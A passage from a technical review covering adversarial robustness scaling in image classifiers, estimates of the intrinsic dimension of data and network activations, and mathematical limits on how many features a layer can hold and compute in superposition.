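where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited.

All these networks have more than the 10⁶ parameters that the law requires for d = 20 and the original 50,000 pictures. Counting the artificial pictures would raise the requirement, but the law may not apply in that case, because the networks generally saw each artificial picture only once and so had little chance to fit the noise.

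Bartoldson and colleagues used the formula to choose N and D and reached a robust accuracy of 73.71 per cent against changes of 8/255. Another of their networks, with 79 million parameters, scored 71.59 per cent, about one percentage point more than an earlier record-holder with 267 million parameters and the same training budget. The earlier network was too large for the number of pictures it had trained on. Under the formula, N and D should increase at about the same rate when the artificial pictures are good, so parameter count alone is a poor guide to robustness.

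Further gains require much more computation. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90 per cent, and that reaching this level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, compared with just over 10²¹ for the paper's best network. This prediction extrapolates over nearly nine orders of magnitude, and a better training method could change it. Progress since then has been slow. In July 2026, the best network on the RobustBench leaderboard had a robust accuracy of 75.28 per cent.

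Some of the remaining failures occur because the attack changed what the picture shows. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked pictures that the best network got wrong. By the team's criteria, 727 of these no longer clearly showed the original class, and some clearly showed another one. Excluding all 727 raises the network's robust accuracy to 79.49 per cent.

The three people would average about 90 per cent on the full test set, assuming they correctly labelled every picture that the network did. Bartoldson and colleagues point out that this is close to the predicted plateau. The match may be partly a coincidence, because the pictures were designed to fool one particular network, not people.

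*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that the success rate of attacks falls by about 13 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. But those attacks were random changes, masks and image corruptions, and none of them searched for the worst change to each image. Larger networks may be much less affected by such changes and still be easy to fool with a gradient attack.

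For language models, *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) measured the training computation needed to bring the success rate of a gradient-guided text attack down to 10 per cent without losing more than two points of ordinary accuracy. This computation grew roughly as model size to a power between 0.55 and 0.66, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much. Larger models learned from fewer attacks, but each round of training took more computation. When the training used a weaker attack based on random tokens, no model reached the target.

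## Is real data low-dimensional, and does that protect a network?

Bubeck and Sellke's law requires far more parameters if photographs have thousands of dimensions than if they have about 20. The lower figure is an estimate of their intrinsic dimension, and it fits the manifold hypothesis that real data lie near a smooth surface with few dimensions.

A low-dimensional data surface should help a classifier be robust. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier requires localized data, meaning data concentrated in a small volume, and a low-dimensional surface has zero volume. But a network also classifies inputs off the surface, in directions where the data never vary, and training may not control its outputs there.

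### Estimating a dimension from distances

Doubling the radius around a point on a line doubles the expected number of other points within that radius. On a flat sheet it multiplies that number by 4, and in d dimensions by 2^d. So when d is large, most of the points within a given radius are almost that far from the centre, and a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours are almost equally far away.

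*Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (2018) uses this to estimate d from the ratio of those two distances. If the data are evenly spread around a point, the nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball that reaches out to the second-nearest. The ratio therefore exceeds x with probability x^(−d). Half of all ratios exceed the value at which x^d = 2, which gives a shortcut that appears in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (2026):

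d = log 2 / log(median ratio).

A median ratio of 1.41 means two dimensions, 1.035 means 20, and 1.0007 means about 1,000. A related method, the maximum likelihood estimator, compares the distances to the k nearest neighbours instead of two.

The participation ratio uses variances instead of neighbours. If the data have variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on along their perpendicular main directions, it is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

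The participation ratio is 3 for three equal variances but only 1.04 for variances of 100, 1 and 1. It differs from intrinsic dimension. The photographs of a vase on a turntable form a closed curve of dimension 1, but if their variance is spread equally over 50 directions, their participation ratio is 50.

Stretching the data can also make the neighbour methods underestimate its dimension. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) points out that multiplying one coordinate by a large factor can bring the measured dimension down to one. For example, 100 random points in a rectangle 1,000 units long and 1 unit wide have an average spacing along its length of ten times its width, so they look like points on a line. Only a much larger sample would reveal the second dimension.

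### Values for photographs

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied the maximum likelihood estimator to standard image sets:

| Image set | Coordinates | Estimate, k = 3 | Estimate, k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 7 | 13 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 3,072 | 9 | 19 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 | 43 |

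These estimates are probably too low. In d dimensions, halving the typical distance to the nearest neighbour takes 2^d times as many points, or about a million times as many for d = 20. High-dimensional data sets never have enough points, so the nearest neighbours are too far away for the formula to fit.

Pope and colleagues measured the effect by adding noise to CIFAR-10 in a known number of directions. With noise in 2,560 directions, the estimate was only 136 to 197, depending on k. With noise in 256 directions, it was 20 to 28, compared with 13 to 21 for the original photographs at the same values of k. They also used an image generator to produce 10,000 pictures of one dog breed from either 64 or 128 random inputs, and the estimates were between 20 and 32 in both cases.

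An estimate of about 20 therefore doesn't rule out a true dimension in the hundreds. Other estimators gave values from 7 to 96 for CIFAR-10, and the two-neighbour method gave a higher dimension for the MNIST digits than for the CIFAR-10 photographs.

Whether real data is low-dimensional also depends on scale. A camera adds a little independent noise to every pixel, so at the finest scale raw photographs vary in as many ways as they have coordinates. The low estimates of dimension describe differences between photographs, which are much larger than this noise. At that larger scale, photographs vary in far fewer ways than random pixels, but the exact number is uncertain.

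### Values inside networks

Researchers also estimate the dimension of a data set's activations at each layer of a network. Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic Dimension of Data Representations in Deep Neural Networks*, found estimates far below the number of neurons in every layer. The estimates rose through the early layers and fell through the later ones, and a lower estimate in the last hidden layer was associated with better test accuracy. Untrained networks and networks trained on random labels did not have this pattern. *Interpretable intrinsic dimension estimation through componentwise calibration of distance and angle* (2026) found the same rise and fall with three estimators in four image networks, using 500 pictures.

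The rise cannot be real. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, prove this for any layer that stretches distances by at most some fixed factor L, which covers nearly all standard layers:

1. The layer sends every input within r of x to an output within Lr of x's output.
2. The ball of radius Lr around the output therefore holds at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x.
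3. If the input data have dimension d near x, the probability in the first ball shrinks as r^d. The probability in the second cannot shrink faster, so the output's dimension is at most d.

The estimators all rely on ratios of neighbour distances, so their agreement doesn't show that the rise is real. The theorem allows the fall in later layers, but estimates from a method that produces a false rise are weak evidence for a fall.

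To find out what affects the estimates, Schulte and Rügamer ran 10,000 Wikipedia prompts through three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The estimates again rose in the early layers, although every layer was 4,096 wide. Distances to near and far neighbours grew by similar amounts, which pushed their ratios towards 1. The estimates also rose and fell with a measure of how evenly the variance is spread over directions. In the rectangle example, a layer that shrinks the long side to 1 would raise the measured dimension from one to two, though the true dimension stays two.

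For language models, the true dimension is not a useful quantity. A model has a finite vocabulary, so its possible prompts, and the activations they produce, form a countable set of separate points, which always has dimension zero.

### More than one smooth surface

Reporting a single dimension for a dataset also assumes that the data have the same dimension everywhere. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) tests an alternative in which the data form several disconnected surfaces whose dimensions may differ. In Schulte and Rügamer's summary of its evidence, images of the same class seem to share one connected region, different classes seem to be disconnected, and the estimated dimension varies from class to class. An estimate for a whole image set then averages over different dimensions.

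Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, tested whether the vectors that language models look up for their tokens lie on a smooth surface. On a smooth surface of dimension d, the number of tokens within a radius r of a given token grows as r^d, so plotting its logarithm against log r gives a straight line with slope d. A significant bend in that line near any token counts against a smooth surface. They also tested a looser hypothesis, under which the slope may fall as the radius grows but may not rise. A thick sheet of paper behaves like this, since it looks three-dimensional close up and two-dimensional farther away.

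| Model | Tokens | Median dimension, small radius | Median dimension, large radius | Tokens that fail the first test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 389 | 14 | 68 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 4,096 | 11 | 33 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 48 | 6 | 40 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 108 | 5 | 54 |

In three of the four models, some tokens also failed the looser test. The strongest rejections had p-values below one in a million after correction for the number of tests. Many of the irregular tokens are word fragments or can appear only at the start of a word.

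Only about one token in a thousand failed the test, though. The test also assumes a limit on how sharply the surface curves, which Robinson and colleagues set by inspecting plots for a sample of tokens, so a surface with sharper bends could fail too. The result refutes the claim that all tokens lie on a gently curved surface with one dimension throughout, but most tokens might still lie near some simpler structure. Robinson and colleagues expect prompts that contain irregular tokens to produce less stable answers, but they leave testing this to future work.

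### What low dimension predicts

In theory, the number of examples needed to learn a class boundary grows exponentially with the data's intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the number of pixels. Pope and colleagues tested this with generated pictures of two dog breeds, varying 16, 32, 64 or 128 of the generator's inputs. The more inputs they varied, the more training pictures a network needed to reach a given test error. Enlarging the pictures from 16 to as many as 256 pixels a side, by copying pixels, made almost no difference.

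The prediction was also fairly accurate for real images. Image sets with higher estimated dimension generally needed more training examples, but some curves crossed when there were few examples, and SVHN and CIFAR-10 were closer together than their estimates suggested. Adding noise in more directions to CIFAR-10 also increased the number of examples needed, although noise also hides part of each image.

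These experiments confirm that learning gets harder as the data's dimension rises, but not that the number of examples needed grows exponentially. Covering a 20-dimensional cube with examples a tenth of its width apart would take about 10²⁰ of them, yet networks classify CIFAR-10 well after training on 50,000 photographs. Low dimension alone can't explain that, so the networks must also use other regularities.

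A similar argument links dimension to scaling laws, the finding that a network's error often falls as a power of the number of training examples, n. If the data has intrinsic dimension d, the distance from a new input to the nearest training example shrinks as n^(−1/d). If the error is proportional to some power c of that distance, it falls as n^(−c/d), so the intrinsic dimension should determine how fast error falls as data is added. This is hard to test. Estimates of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension range from 7 to 96, which makes the predicted exponent uncertain by a factor of nearly 14. The exponent also depends on c, which depends on how smoothly the right answer varies with the input, so a match with one measured curve would be weak evidence.

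### Directions that training never touches

Low-dimensional data help a network learn from few examples, but they can also make the network easier to attack. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that this vulnerability can arise when the data lie exactly in a linear subspace and never use the directions perpendicular to it.

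The network has m hidden ReLU neurons. It multiplies each neuron's output by a fixed output weight of +1/√m or −1/√m, adds the results, and outputs the sign of the sum. Each input weight starts training at a random value with variance 1/d.

Gradient descent changes a neuron's weight vector only by adding multiples of training inputs. These inputs all lie in the subspace, so the part of the weight vector perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value throughout training. The earlier theorems about random networks left open whether trained networks resemble them, but here the trained network does in the perpendicular part of its weights.

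This part has no effect on the data, but an attacker can use it. If k neurons are active on an input, Melamed and colleagues show that the output almost certainly has a slope of at least

√(kℓ/(2md))

in the unused directions. For example, 216 directions hold 95 per cent of the variance of CIFAR-10. If the photographs lay exactly in those directions, ℓ would be 2,856, and with half the neurons active the slope would be at least 0.48 per unit of Euclidean distance.

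A steep slope does not prove that the label changes, so they also construct an attack. To turn a positive answer negative, they add up the perpendicular parts of the weight vectors of all neurons with negative output weights, then subtract those of all neurons with positive ones. A step in this direction raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight and lowers the input of every neuron with a positive one. This happens because each weight vector has a large inner product with its own perpendicular part but small ones with the other neurons' perpendicular parts, which are random, and random vectors in many dimensions are nearly orthogonal. The same direction works for every positively labelled input, and its reverse works for the others, though the length of the step differs between inputs.

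If the subspace leaves a fixed share of the directions unused, the attack needs a step at most proportional to the network's original output. For the training examples closest to the decision boundary, that output grows no faster than (log d)², where d is the input dimension. The length of an input grows like √d if the typical size of its coordinates stays fixed as d grows. In high enough dimensions, the attack on these examples is therefore tiny compared with the input.

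Real pictures have too few coordinates for the proof of the attack to apply. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1)·log(m²d), which allows at most eight hidden neurons for a picture with 3,072 coordinates. The slope result has no such condition.

The paper proves that two changes to training reduce the slope in the unused directions:

- **Smaller starting weights.** Reducing their variance from 1/d to 1/(2d²) limits the slope to 1/√d. An attack in the unused directions would then have to be about as long as the input itself, if the slope stays that small along the way.
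- **L2 regularization.** This adds a penalty for large weights, which multiplies the unused part of every weight vector by a number slightly below 1 at each step. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty strength of 0.0005, about 87,000 steps reduce the slope as much as the smaller starting weights do.

In experiments with three-layer networks on MNIST digits reduced to a 32-dimensional subspace, smaller starting weights in the first layer made the networks harder to attack, both when attacks were limited to directions outside the subspace and when they could use any direction. The smaller weights had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace, so this method does little to prevent errors on realistic inputs.

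The digits enlarged by copying pixels, from the previous section, are an example of this mechanism, because copies of a pixel never differ in a clean picture. Photographs fit it less exactly. The 2,856 minor directions of CIFAR-10 hold 5 per cent of the variance, so training does change the weights along them, though probably slowly. A low-dimensional curved surface can also extend in every direction, and Melamed and colleagues leave curved surfaces as an open problem.

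### Noise images that a network labels "cat"

Salvatore and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to the dimension of the network's categories, not that of the data. They define a network's perceptual manifold for "cat" as the set of all possible pictures to which it assigns a "cat" probability above 0.9. They sample this set by starting from uniform random noise, repeatedly adjusting the picture to raise the probability of "cat", and stopping when it passes 0.9.

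They drew a million such samples for each class from an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78 per cent accuracy on unchanged pictures and 0 per cent under attack. The samples had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072, compared with about 10 for the photographs in a class. The two-neighbour estimates of dimension were at least 500 for the samples and about 20 for the photographs. For ImageNet classes, samples from a standard ResNet-50 had a participation ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528.

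CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture matches a text, gave similar results. Salvatore and colleagues collected pictures with a similarity above 0.6 to texts such as "a photo of a bedroom", and found that their participation ratio was above 135,000. The ratio was about the same when the text was a string of random letters. All the pictures looked like noise.

They argue that a set with so many dimensions fills most of the space, so every picture must be close to it. To make this precise, they model the set as a d-dimensional ellipsoid with a random centre in a D-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance from a random point to it is roughly

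(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The difference between two random coordinates has a variance of 1/6, so each of the D − d directions that the ellipsoid lacks adds 1/6 to the squared distance. In the other d directions, the point is typically √(d/6) from the centre, and the second term is the square of whatever part of that distance lies outside the ellipsoid.

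For D = 3,072 and d = 20, the formula gives about 509, a distance of 22.6. For a full-dimensional ellipsoid with radii between 6 and 30, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 50, or a distance of 7.1. (The formula itself gives only 11, because it replaces the ellipsoid with a sphere.)

They also compared 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench. Networks with higher robust accuracy had lower participation ratios, down to about 250 for the most robust. As the ratio fell, the squared distance from the starting noise to the finished sample rose from almost zero to about 600. The ImageNet networks they tested followed the same trend. In the most robust CIFAR-10 networks, a few samples from the classes with the lowest ratios were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer.

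### Does the dimension explain the attacks?

The intrinsic dimension of these sets can't explain why some networks are more robust than others, because it is 3,072 for all of them. A network's probabilities change continuously with the picture, so if "cat" has a probability above 0.9 for one picture, it stays above 0.9 for all pictures close enough to it, in every direction. Robustness even requires this many dimensions, since a network that keeps the label "cat" under every change of up to 8/255 gives that label to a small 3,072-dimensional cube around the photograph.

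The set of pictures that people would call cats also has 3,072 dimensions, because a cat photograph with faint static still looks like a cat. The comparison is between the figure of 20, which describes a collection of photographs, and the dimension of everything that a network accepts.

The participation ratio avoids this objection because it depends on variance. Suppose a class of photographs has a ratio of 10 and its pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding independent noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 to every pixel value raises the intrinsic dimension to 3,072 but the participation ratio only to 10.3. Tolerance of faint noise therefore can't explain a ratio of 3,060.

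The random noise that the samples started from can explain their high participation ratios. A million pictures of pure uniform noise with 3,072 coordinates have a participation ratio of about 3,063, just below 3,072 because the sample is finite. The ordinary network's samples have a ratio of 3,060, almost the same as pure noise, because the program hardly had to change the noise. At ImageNet size, a million pure noise pictures would have a ratio of about 131,000, so the high figures for the ResNet-50 and CLIP are also roughly what noise alone would produce. This explains why random letters did as well as "a photo of a bedroom".

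The "cat" set can have a ratio of 3,060 without filling the cube. A picture can't have a probability above 0.9 for two classes, so the ten sets don't overlap, and on average each holds at most a tenth of the volume. The distance in the ellipsoid formula also depends on size as much as on dimension. With d = 3,072 but R = 1, the squared distance is 468, almost as large as for the 20-dimensional ellipsoid. Even the large ellipsoid is at a distance of 7.1, about four times the 1.7 that the usual CIFAR-10 attack can reach.

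Concentration of measure explains the short distances better. The experimenters drew the starting pictures uniformly from the cube, so the half-space argument behind the cube theorem applies to them exactly. At least half of all noise pictures lie within a Euclidean distance of 1.9 of any set that fills one millionth of the cube, whatever the set's shape. A class can therefore be close to almost all noise while taking up very little space. The argument does not apply to photographs, which are not spread evenly over the cube.

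The method itself produces part of the correlation across the 18 networks. The farther a program has to move a noise picture, the less of the original noise remains, and the lower the participation ratio tends to be. The fixed threshold of 0.9 adds to this effect. Robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent on test photographs, whereas ordinary networks often exceed 95 per cent. To reach 0.9, the program must therefore raise a robust network's confidence well above its usual level, which takes a larger change to the picture.

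Some of the evidence doesn't depend on dimension. Salvatore and colleagues also started from photographs of other classes and measured how far the program had to move them before the network classified them as "truck". Across networks, these distances correlated closely with the distances from noise. Adversarial training uses only pictures near photographs, yet it also seems to make a class harder to reach from noise. The recognisable horses and dogs suggest that robust networks depend more on features that people can see.

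We do not yet know whether lowering the participation ratio makes a network more robust, because nobody trained these networks to reduce it. A low ratio is not necessary for moderate robustness, since one of the 18 networks had a robust accuracy of 43 per cent with a participation ratio of at least 1,397 for every class. That network's samples still looked like noise.

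## How many features can a layer hold?

Researchers who study activations instead of inputs usually treat high-dimensional geometry as a resource rather than a problem. A layer of d neurons has only d mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many nearly perpendicular ones, and they often conclude from this that the layer can hold exponentially many features.

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "mentions a dog". It is usually modelled as a direction in a layer's activations. Superposition means representing more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) cites a study that identified millions of interpretable features in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet.

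At realistic sizes, the number of directions that fit into the space is very different from the number of features that a later layer can read back, and both are very different from the number that it can compute with. The common conclusion does not distinguish between these three numbers.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied superposition in a network small enough to inspect. Each of m features has a value x, which is zero on most inputs, and a direction a in a space of d dimensions, where d is smaller than m. The activations are the sum

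h = x₁a₁ + x₂a₂ + … + x_m a_m.

To recover a feature, the network takes the inner product of h with that feature's direction, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU. Training adjusts the directions and constants to make the recovered values match the originals.

If the features are often active, a network with two dimensions gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the rest. As the features become sparser, so that fewer are active at once, it represents more of them along directions that are not all perpendicular, though it may still drop some. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) studies a version in which all features matter equally, and distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which some features' vectors shrink to almost nothing.

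Overlap makes the readings less accurate. If all directions have length 1, the inner product of h with a feature's direction equals the feature's value plus a contribution from every other active feature, in proportion to how much the two directions overlap. The sum of these contributions is called interference.

### How many directions fit?

Any m points can be mapped into a number of dimensions proportional to (log m)/ε² with every distance changed by at most a fraction ε, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. Applying the lemma to m perpendicular vectors, one per feature, gives m nearly perpendicular vectors in far fewer dimensions.

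For directions alone, there is a short proof. By the inequality from the first section, two random directions overlap by ε or more with probability at most 2e^(−dε²/2). Among m random directions there are m(m − 1)/2 pairs, so the probability that any pair overlaps by ε or more is below m²e^(−dε²/2). Whenever this is less than 1, a set of m directions with all overlaps below ε must exist. The space therefore has room for at least about e^(dε²/4) directions:

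| Largest overlap allowed | d = 768 | d = 4,096 | d = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 2 | 13 | 167 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 28,000 | 780 million |
| 0.2 | 2,200 | 6 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10³⁵ |

The guaranteed number of directions grows exponentially with the dimension d, but the exponent also contains ε², which is tiny when the allowed overlap ε is small. In 4,096 dimensions with an overlap of 0.05, the formula guarantees only 13 directions, although the space has 4,096 exactly perpendicular ones. The formula gives a minimum, so a small value doesn't show that few directions fit.

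Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, applied a bound of this kind to Llama 2 7B, a language model with 4,096-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. For an allowed overlap of 0.0645, a standard version of the bound gives 8.4 directions. Guha then generated random vectors, kept the best of 1,000 draws at each size, and fitted the constant in the formula to the results. This raised the figure to 277. Because 277 is far below 32,000, Guha concluded that training packs vectors much more efficiently than chance.

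Guha set the allowed overlap in that comparison, 0.0645, at the mean cosine between all pairs of Llama's token vectors plus two standard deviations. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2 per cent of values lie above that point, which for 32,000 tokens means more than ten million pairs. But the figure of 277 requires every pair to lie below it. Llama's tokens don't meet that condition, so they don't beat the random vectors at the same task.

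Random vectors would fail the comparison too. In 4,096 dimensions their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, so Guha's rule would set the allowed overlap at 0.031. At that limit, the fitted formula gives fewer than four directions, however many random vectors there are. The largest overlap among 32,000 random directions is about 0.094, three times the limit. The rule gives 0.0645 for Llama, compared with 0.031 for random vectors, so Llama's token vectors are less spread out than random ones, probably in part because related words have similar vectors.

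Guha is right that carefully arranged vectors can overlap less than random ones. A program that repeatedly adjusted up to 32,000 vectors to reduce their worst overlap got it much lower than chance would. Guha's formula for these results implies a worst overlap of about 0.025 for 32,000 vectors in 4,096 dimensions. Guha also estimates that about 40 million vectors would fit at an overlap of 0.0645, but that is more than a thousand times the largest set tested. A simpler formula that Guha fitted to the same data gives about 2 billion.

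### Reading features back

Suppose k features are active in a layer with d dimensions, each with a value of 1 and a random direction. Each one's overlap with the direction being read is typically about 1/√d and is equally likely to be positive or negative. The overlaps partly cancel, so their sum, the interference, is typically about √(k/d). In 4,096 dimensions, that is 0.05 for 10 active features, 0.16 for 100 and 0.49 for 1,000.

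The total number of features, m, does not appear in this formula because inactive features cause no interference. It matters only when all m readings have to be right at once, since the largest of many random errors is bigger than a typical one. Even then, the dependence is only logarithmic, so sparsity matters much more than the number of features.

A much stricter requirement is that the readings be right for every possible combination of k active features. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, asked how many dimensions this takes with a linear readout, which recovers a feature by projecting the activations onto one direction. That direction need not be the one that represents the feature. For a fixed permitted error ε, they proved that a number of dimensions proportional to

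k² log m

is enough, and that the number must be at least proportional to

(k²/log k) · log(m/k).

A layer can represent features as nearly perpendicular directions. If the overlap between every two directions is below ε/k, then k active features with values between −1 and 1 can't cause an error larger than ε. The width this requires grows almost with the square of the number of active features, but only logarithmically with the total number of features.

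The lower bound has to cover every possible choice of directions:

1. Make a table of how strongly each readout responds to each feature. The entries on the diagonal must be close to 1. The table's rank, which is the number of independent rows, can't exceed d.
2. By a theorem of Noga Alon, a large table with ones on the diagonal and only small entries elsewhere has a high rank. If d is too small, every sufficiently large group of features therefore contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k.
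3. Turán's theorem, a result about networks of points and links, then implies that there are very many such pairs. At least one readout must respond this strongly to 2k other features.
4. At least k of those responses have the same sign. When those k features are active together, their interference adds up to more than ε.

The quadratic growth comes from this last step, which picks the worst combination. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, asked instead how many dimensions are enough for one given set of k active features, if the directions are random. Without added noise, all m readings are within ε of the true values, except with probability δ, if d is at least

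(2k/ε²) · ln(2m/δ).

This grows in proportion to k, not k². Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions and a million features that are either on (1) or off (0), so rounding gives the correct value whenever the error is below 0.5. The argument from nearly perpendicular directions guarantees correct readings for every combination of up to 4 active features. Vompa's formula allows 26 active features with a failure probability of 1 per cent. It allows 41 if the layer has a thousand features in total, and 19 if it has a billion.

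Vompa's result is consistent with the lower bound of Garg and colleagues, because a layer with 26 active features can be right on nearly all combinations and badly wrong on a few. Linear readout needs many more dimensions only if it has to be right on those few too. For a trained network, it matters whether the combinations that occur in real text are typical, and Vompa's proof assumes that the directions are independent of which features are active. Vompa tested the theory in simulations with random directions, and a normal approximation predicted the failure rate well when failures were rare. Vompa describes the connection to language models as speculative.

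### Readouts that are not linear

The toy model can do better than a linear readout because it applies a ReLU. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives an example with two features in a single dimension. Each feature is on with probability p, independently of the other, and the activation is h = x₁ − x₂. The network reads the features as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is on, its reading is 1 and the other is 0. The readout fails only when both are on, because h is then 0 and so are both readings. For p = 0.01, this happens once in 10,000 inputs, and the readout explains 99 per cent of each feature's variance.

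A linear readout of x₁ can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. To be right both when neither feature is on and when only x₁ is on, it has to return h itself. But when only x₂ is on, h is −1 and the answer should be 0. The best linear readout explains exactly half of the variance in x₁, however rare the features are. So a researcher who fits a linear readout and gets a poor score can't conclude that the feature is missing.

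Garg and colleagues also proved that adding a constant and a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, does not remove the nearly quadratic requirement. The example above is consistent with this theorem because the theorem covers every combination of k active features, including the rare ones on which the ReLU readout fails. The ReLU greatly reduces the average error but hardly changes the worst error.

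More elaborate methods can reduce the worst error as well. Of all the sets of feature values that would produce the observed activations, sparse optimization selects the one with the smallest sum of absolute values. With suitable directions, such as random ones, it recovers every combination of k active features exactly in a number of dimensions proportional to k log(m/k). This is a classical result from compressed sensing, the theory of reconstructing sparse signals from few measurements.

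Spreading feature directions far apart does not always make the features recoverable. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart in a plane are as spread out as possible, but they sum to zero. If all three features are on with equal values, the activations are the same as when none is on, so no readout, linear or nonlinear, can distinguish the two cases.

Such a search takes many steps, so a single layer cannot carry it out. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the usual design of language models, can run this type of search over several layers. We don't know to what extent trained models do this.

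### Computing with features

A layer that only preserves features computes nothing new from them. Garg and colleagues point out that the next layer can apply only as many linear readouts as it has neurons. If a layer with a million readable features is followed by 4,096 neurons, most features can't have their own neuron. To compute new features from most of the old ones, the network has to share neurons among computations.

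Adler and Shavit studied this with a simple task. The inputs are m features that are on or off, and each of M outputs should be on if a particular pair of inputs is on. A network must be able to perform any version of the task, with its parameters determining which pairs it uses and in what order the outputs appear. They found a lower bound by counting:

1. The M outputs can appear in M! different orders, and each order is a different task.
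2. Different tasks need different parameters, so the parameters must contain at least log₂(M!) bits, which is roughly M log₂ M.
3. If a network has a fixed number of layers with n neurons each, and a fixed number of bits per parameter, its parameters contain a number of bits proportional to n².
4. So n must be at least proportional to √(M log M), and n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features.

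For example, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of 16-bit weights contains 268 million bits, enough to specify the order of at most about 12 million outputs. In the table above, 6 × 10¹⁷ directions fit at an overlap of 0.2, so the limit on computed outputs is far lower than the number of directions.

The proof makes no assumption about the activation function or the connections, and a longer version allows errors on a fixed share of the inputs. But the bound applies to networks that must be able to perform any task in a large family, so one particular task may need far fewer neurons. The bound is also weaker if the order of the outputs doesn't matter.

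Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the limit, using a number of neurons proportional to √M log M. In the simplest case, where each input belongs to only one pair, every output gets its own random set of neurons. Both inputs of the pair feed every neuron in that set. Each neuron subtracts 1 from its total input and applies a ReLU, so it responds only if both inputs are on. The sets overlap, which causes some stray activity. The network averages over each set to weaken this activity, then removes the rest with a threshold. The outputs are exact, so any number of these computations can be chained.

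This construction assumes that at most two inputs are on at once. Allowing up to v inputs to be on multiplies the number of neurons by about v · 2^v · log m. For v = 10, v · 2^v alone is 10,240.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer that computes the AND of every pair of inputs. Each neuron is connected to a random subset of the inputs and responds if at least two of them are on. A readout checks whether two particular inputs are both on by averaging all the neurons connected to both. If few inputs are on, other pairs rarely activate many of the same neurons, so the average is accurate.

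If the m inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons needed grows only as √m, ignoring logarithmic factors, although there are about m²/2 outputs. This is consistent with Adler and Shavit's bound, even though it seems to be fewer neurons than the bound allows, because computing all the pairs is a single fixed task and the parameters don't have to specify which pairs to compute.

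The logarithmic factors can be large. When the inputs are not in superposition, the number of neurons is proportional to (log m)⁸/ε², where ε is the permitted error. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, (log₂ m)⁸ is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰. If ε is 0.1, dividing by ε² raises this to about 2.5 × 10¹². Using one neuron for each pair of inputs would take only 5 × 10¹¹ neurons, so at this size the proof does not guarantee any saving.

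Small errors also build up across successive layers of this kind. Hänni and colleagues insert layers that correct these errors, so a network of width d can imitate a logical circuit of width about d^1.5, again ignoring logarithms, on almost all sparse inputs.

They also proved that a wide enough layer with random weights makes the AND of every pair of features readable without any training. So being able to read "French and about dogs" from a layer doesn't show that the network learned to compute it or uses it.

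### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Braun and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a 50-neuron network trained to compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A simple solution is to give 50 inputs a neuron each and ignore the others. The trained network had a lower error than this solution, which suggested that it was computing all 100 in superposition.

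Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found another explanation for the network's advantage over the simple solution. A connection that carried the inputs past the neurons also mixed them slightly, so the network in effect had to produce the 100 ReLUs plus a weighted sum of the other inputs. The advantage depended on the amount of mixing and disappeared without it.

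In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim removed the connection that caused the mixing. (Heimersheim also worked on the study by Bhagat and colleagues.) The network still learned the simple solution when trained on the squared error, but it seemed to compute all 100 functions when trained on the fourth power of the error.

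This is probably because a fourth power gives more weight to large errors than a square does. One error of 1, from ignoring an input, and ten errors of 0.3, from interference, have similar sums of squares (1 and 0.9), but their fourth powers add up to 1 and 0.08.

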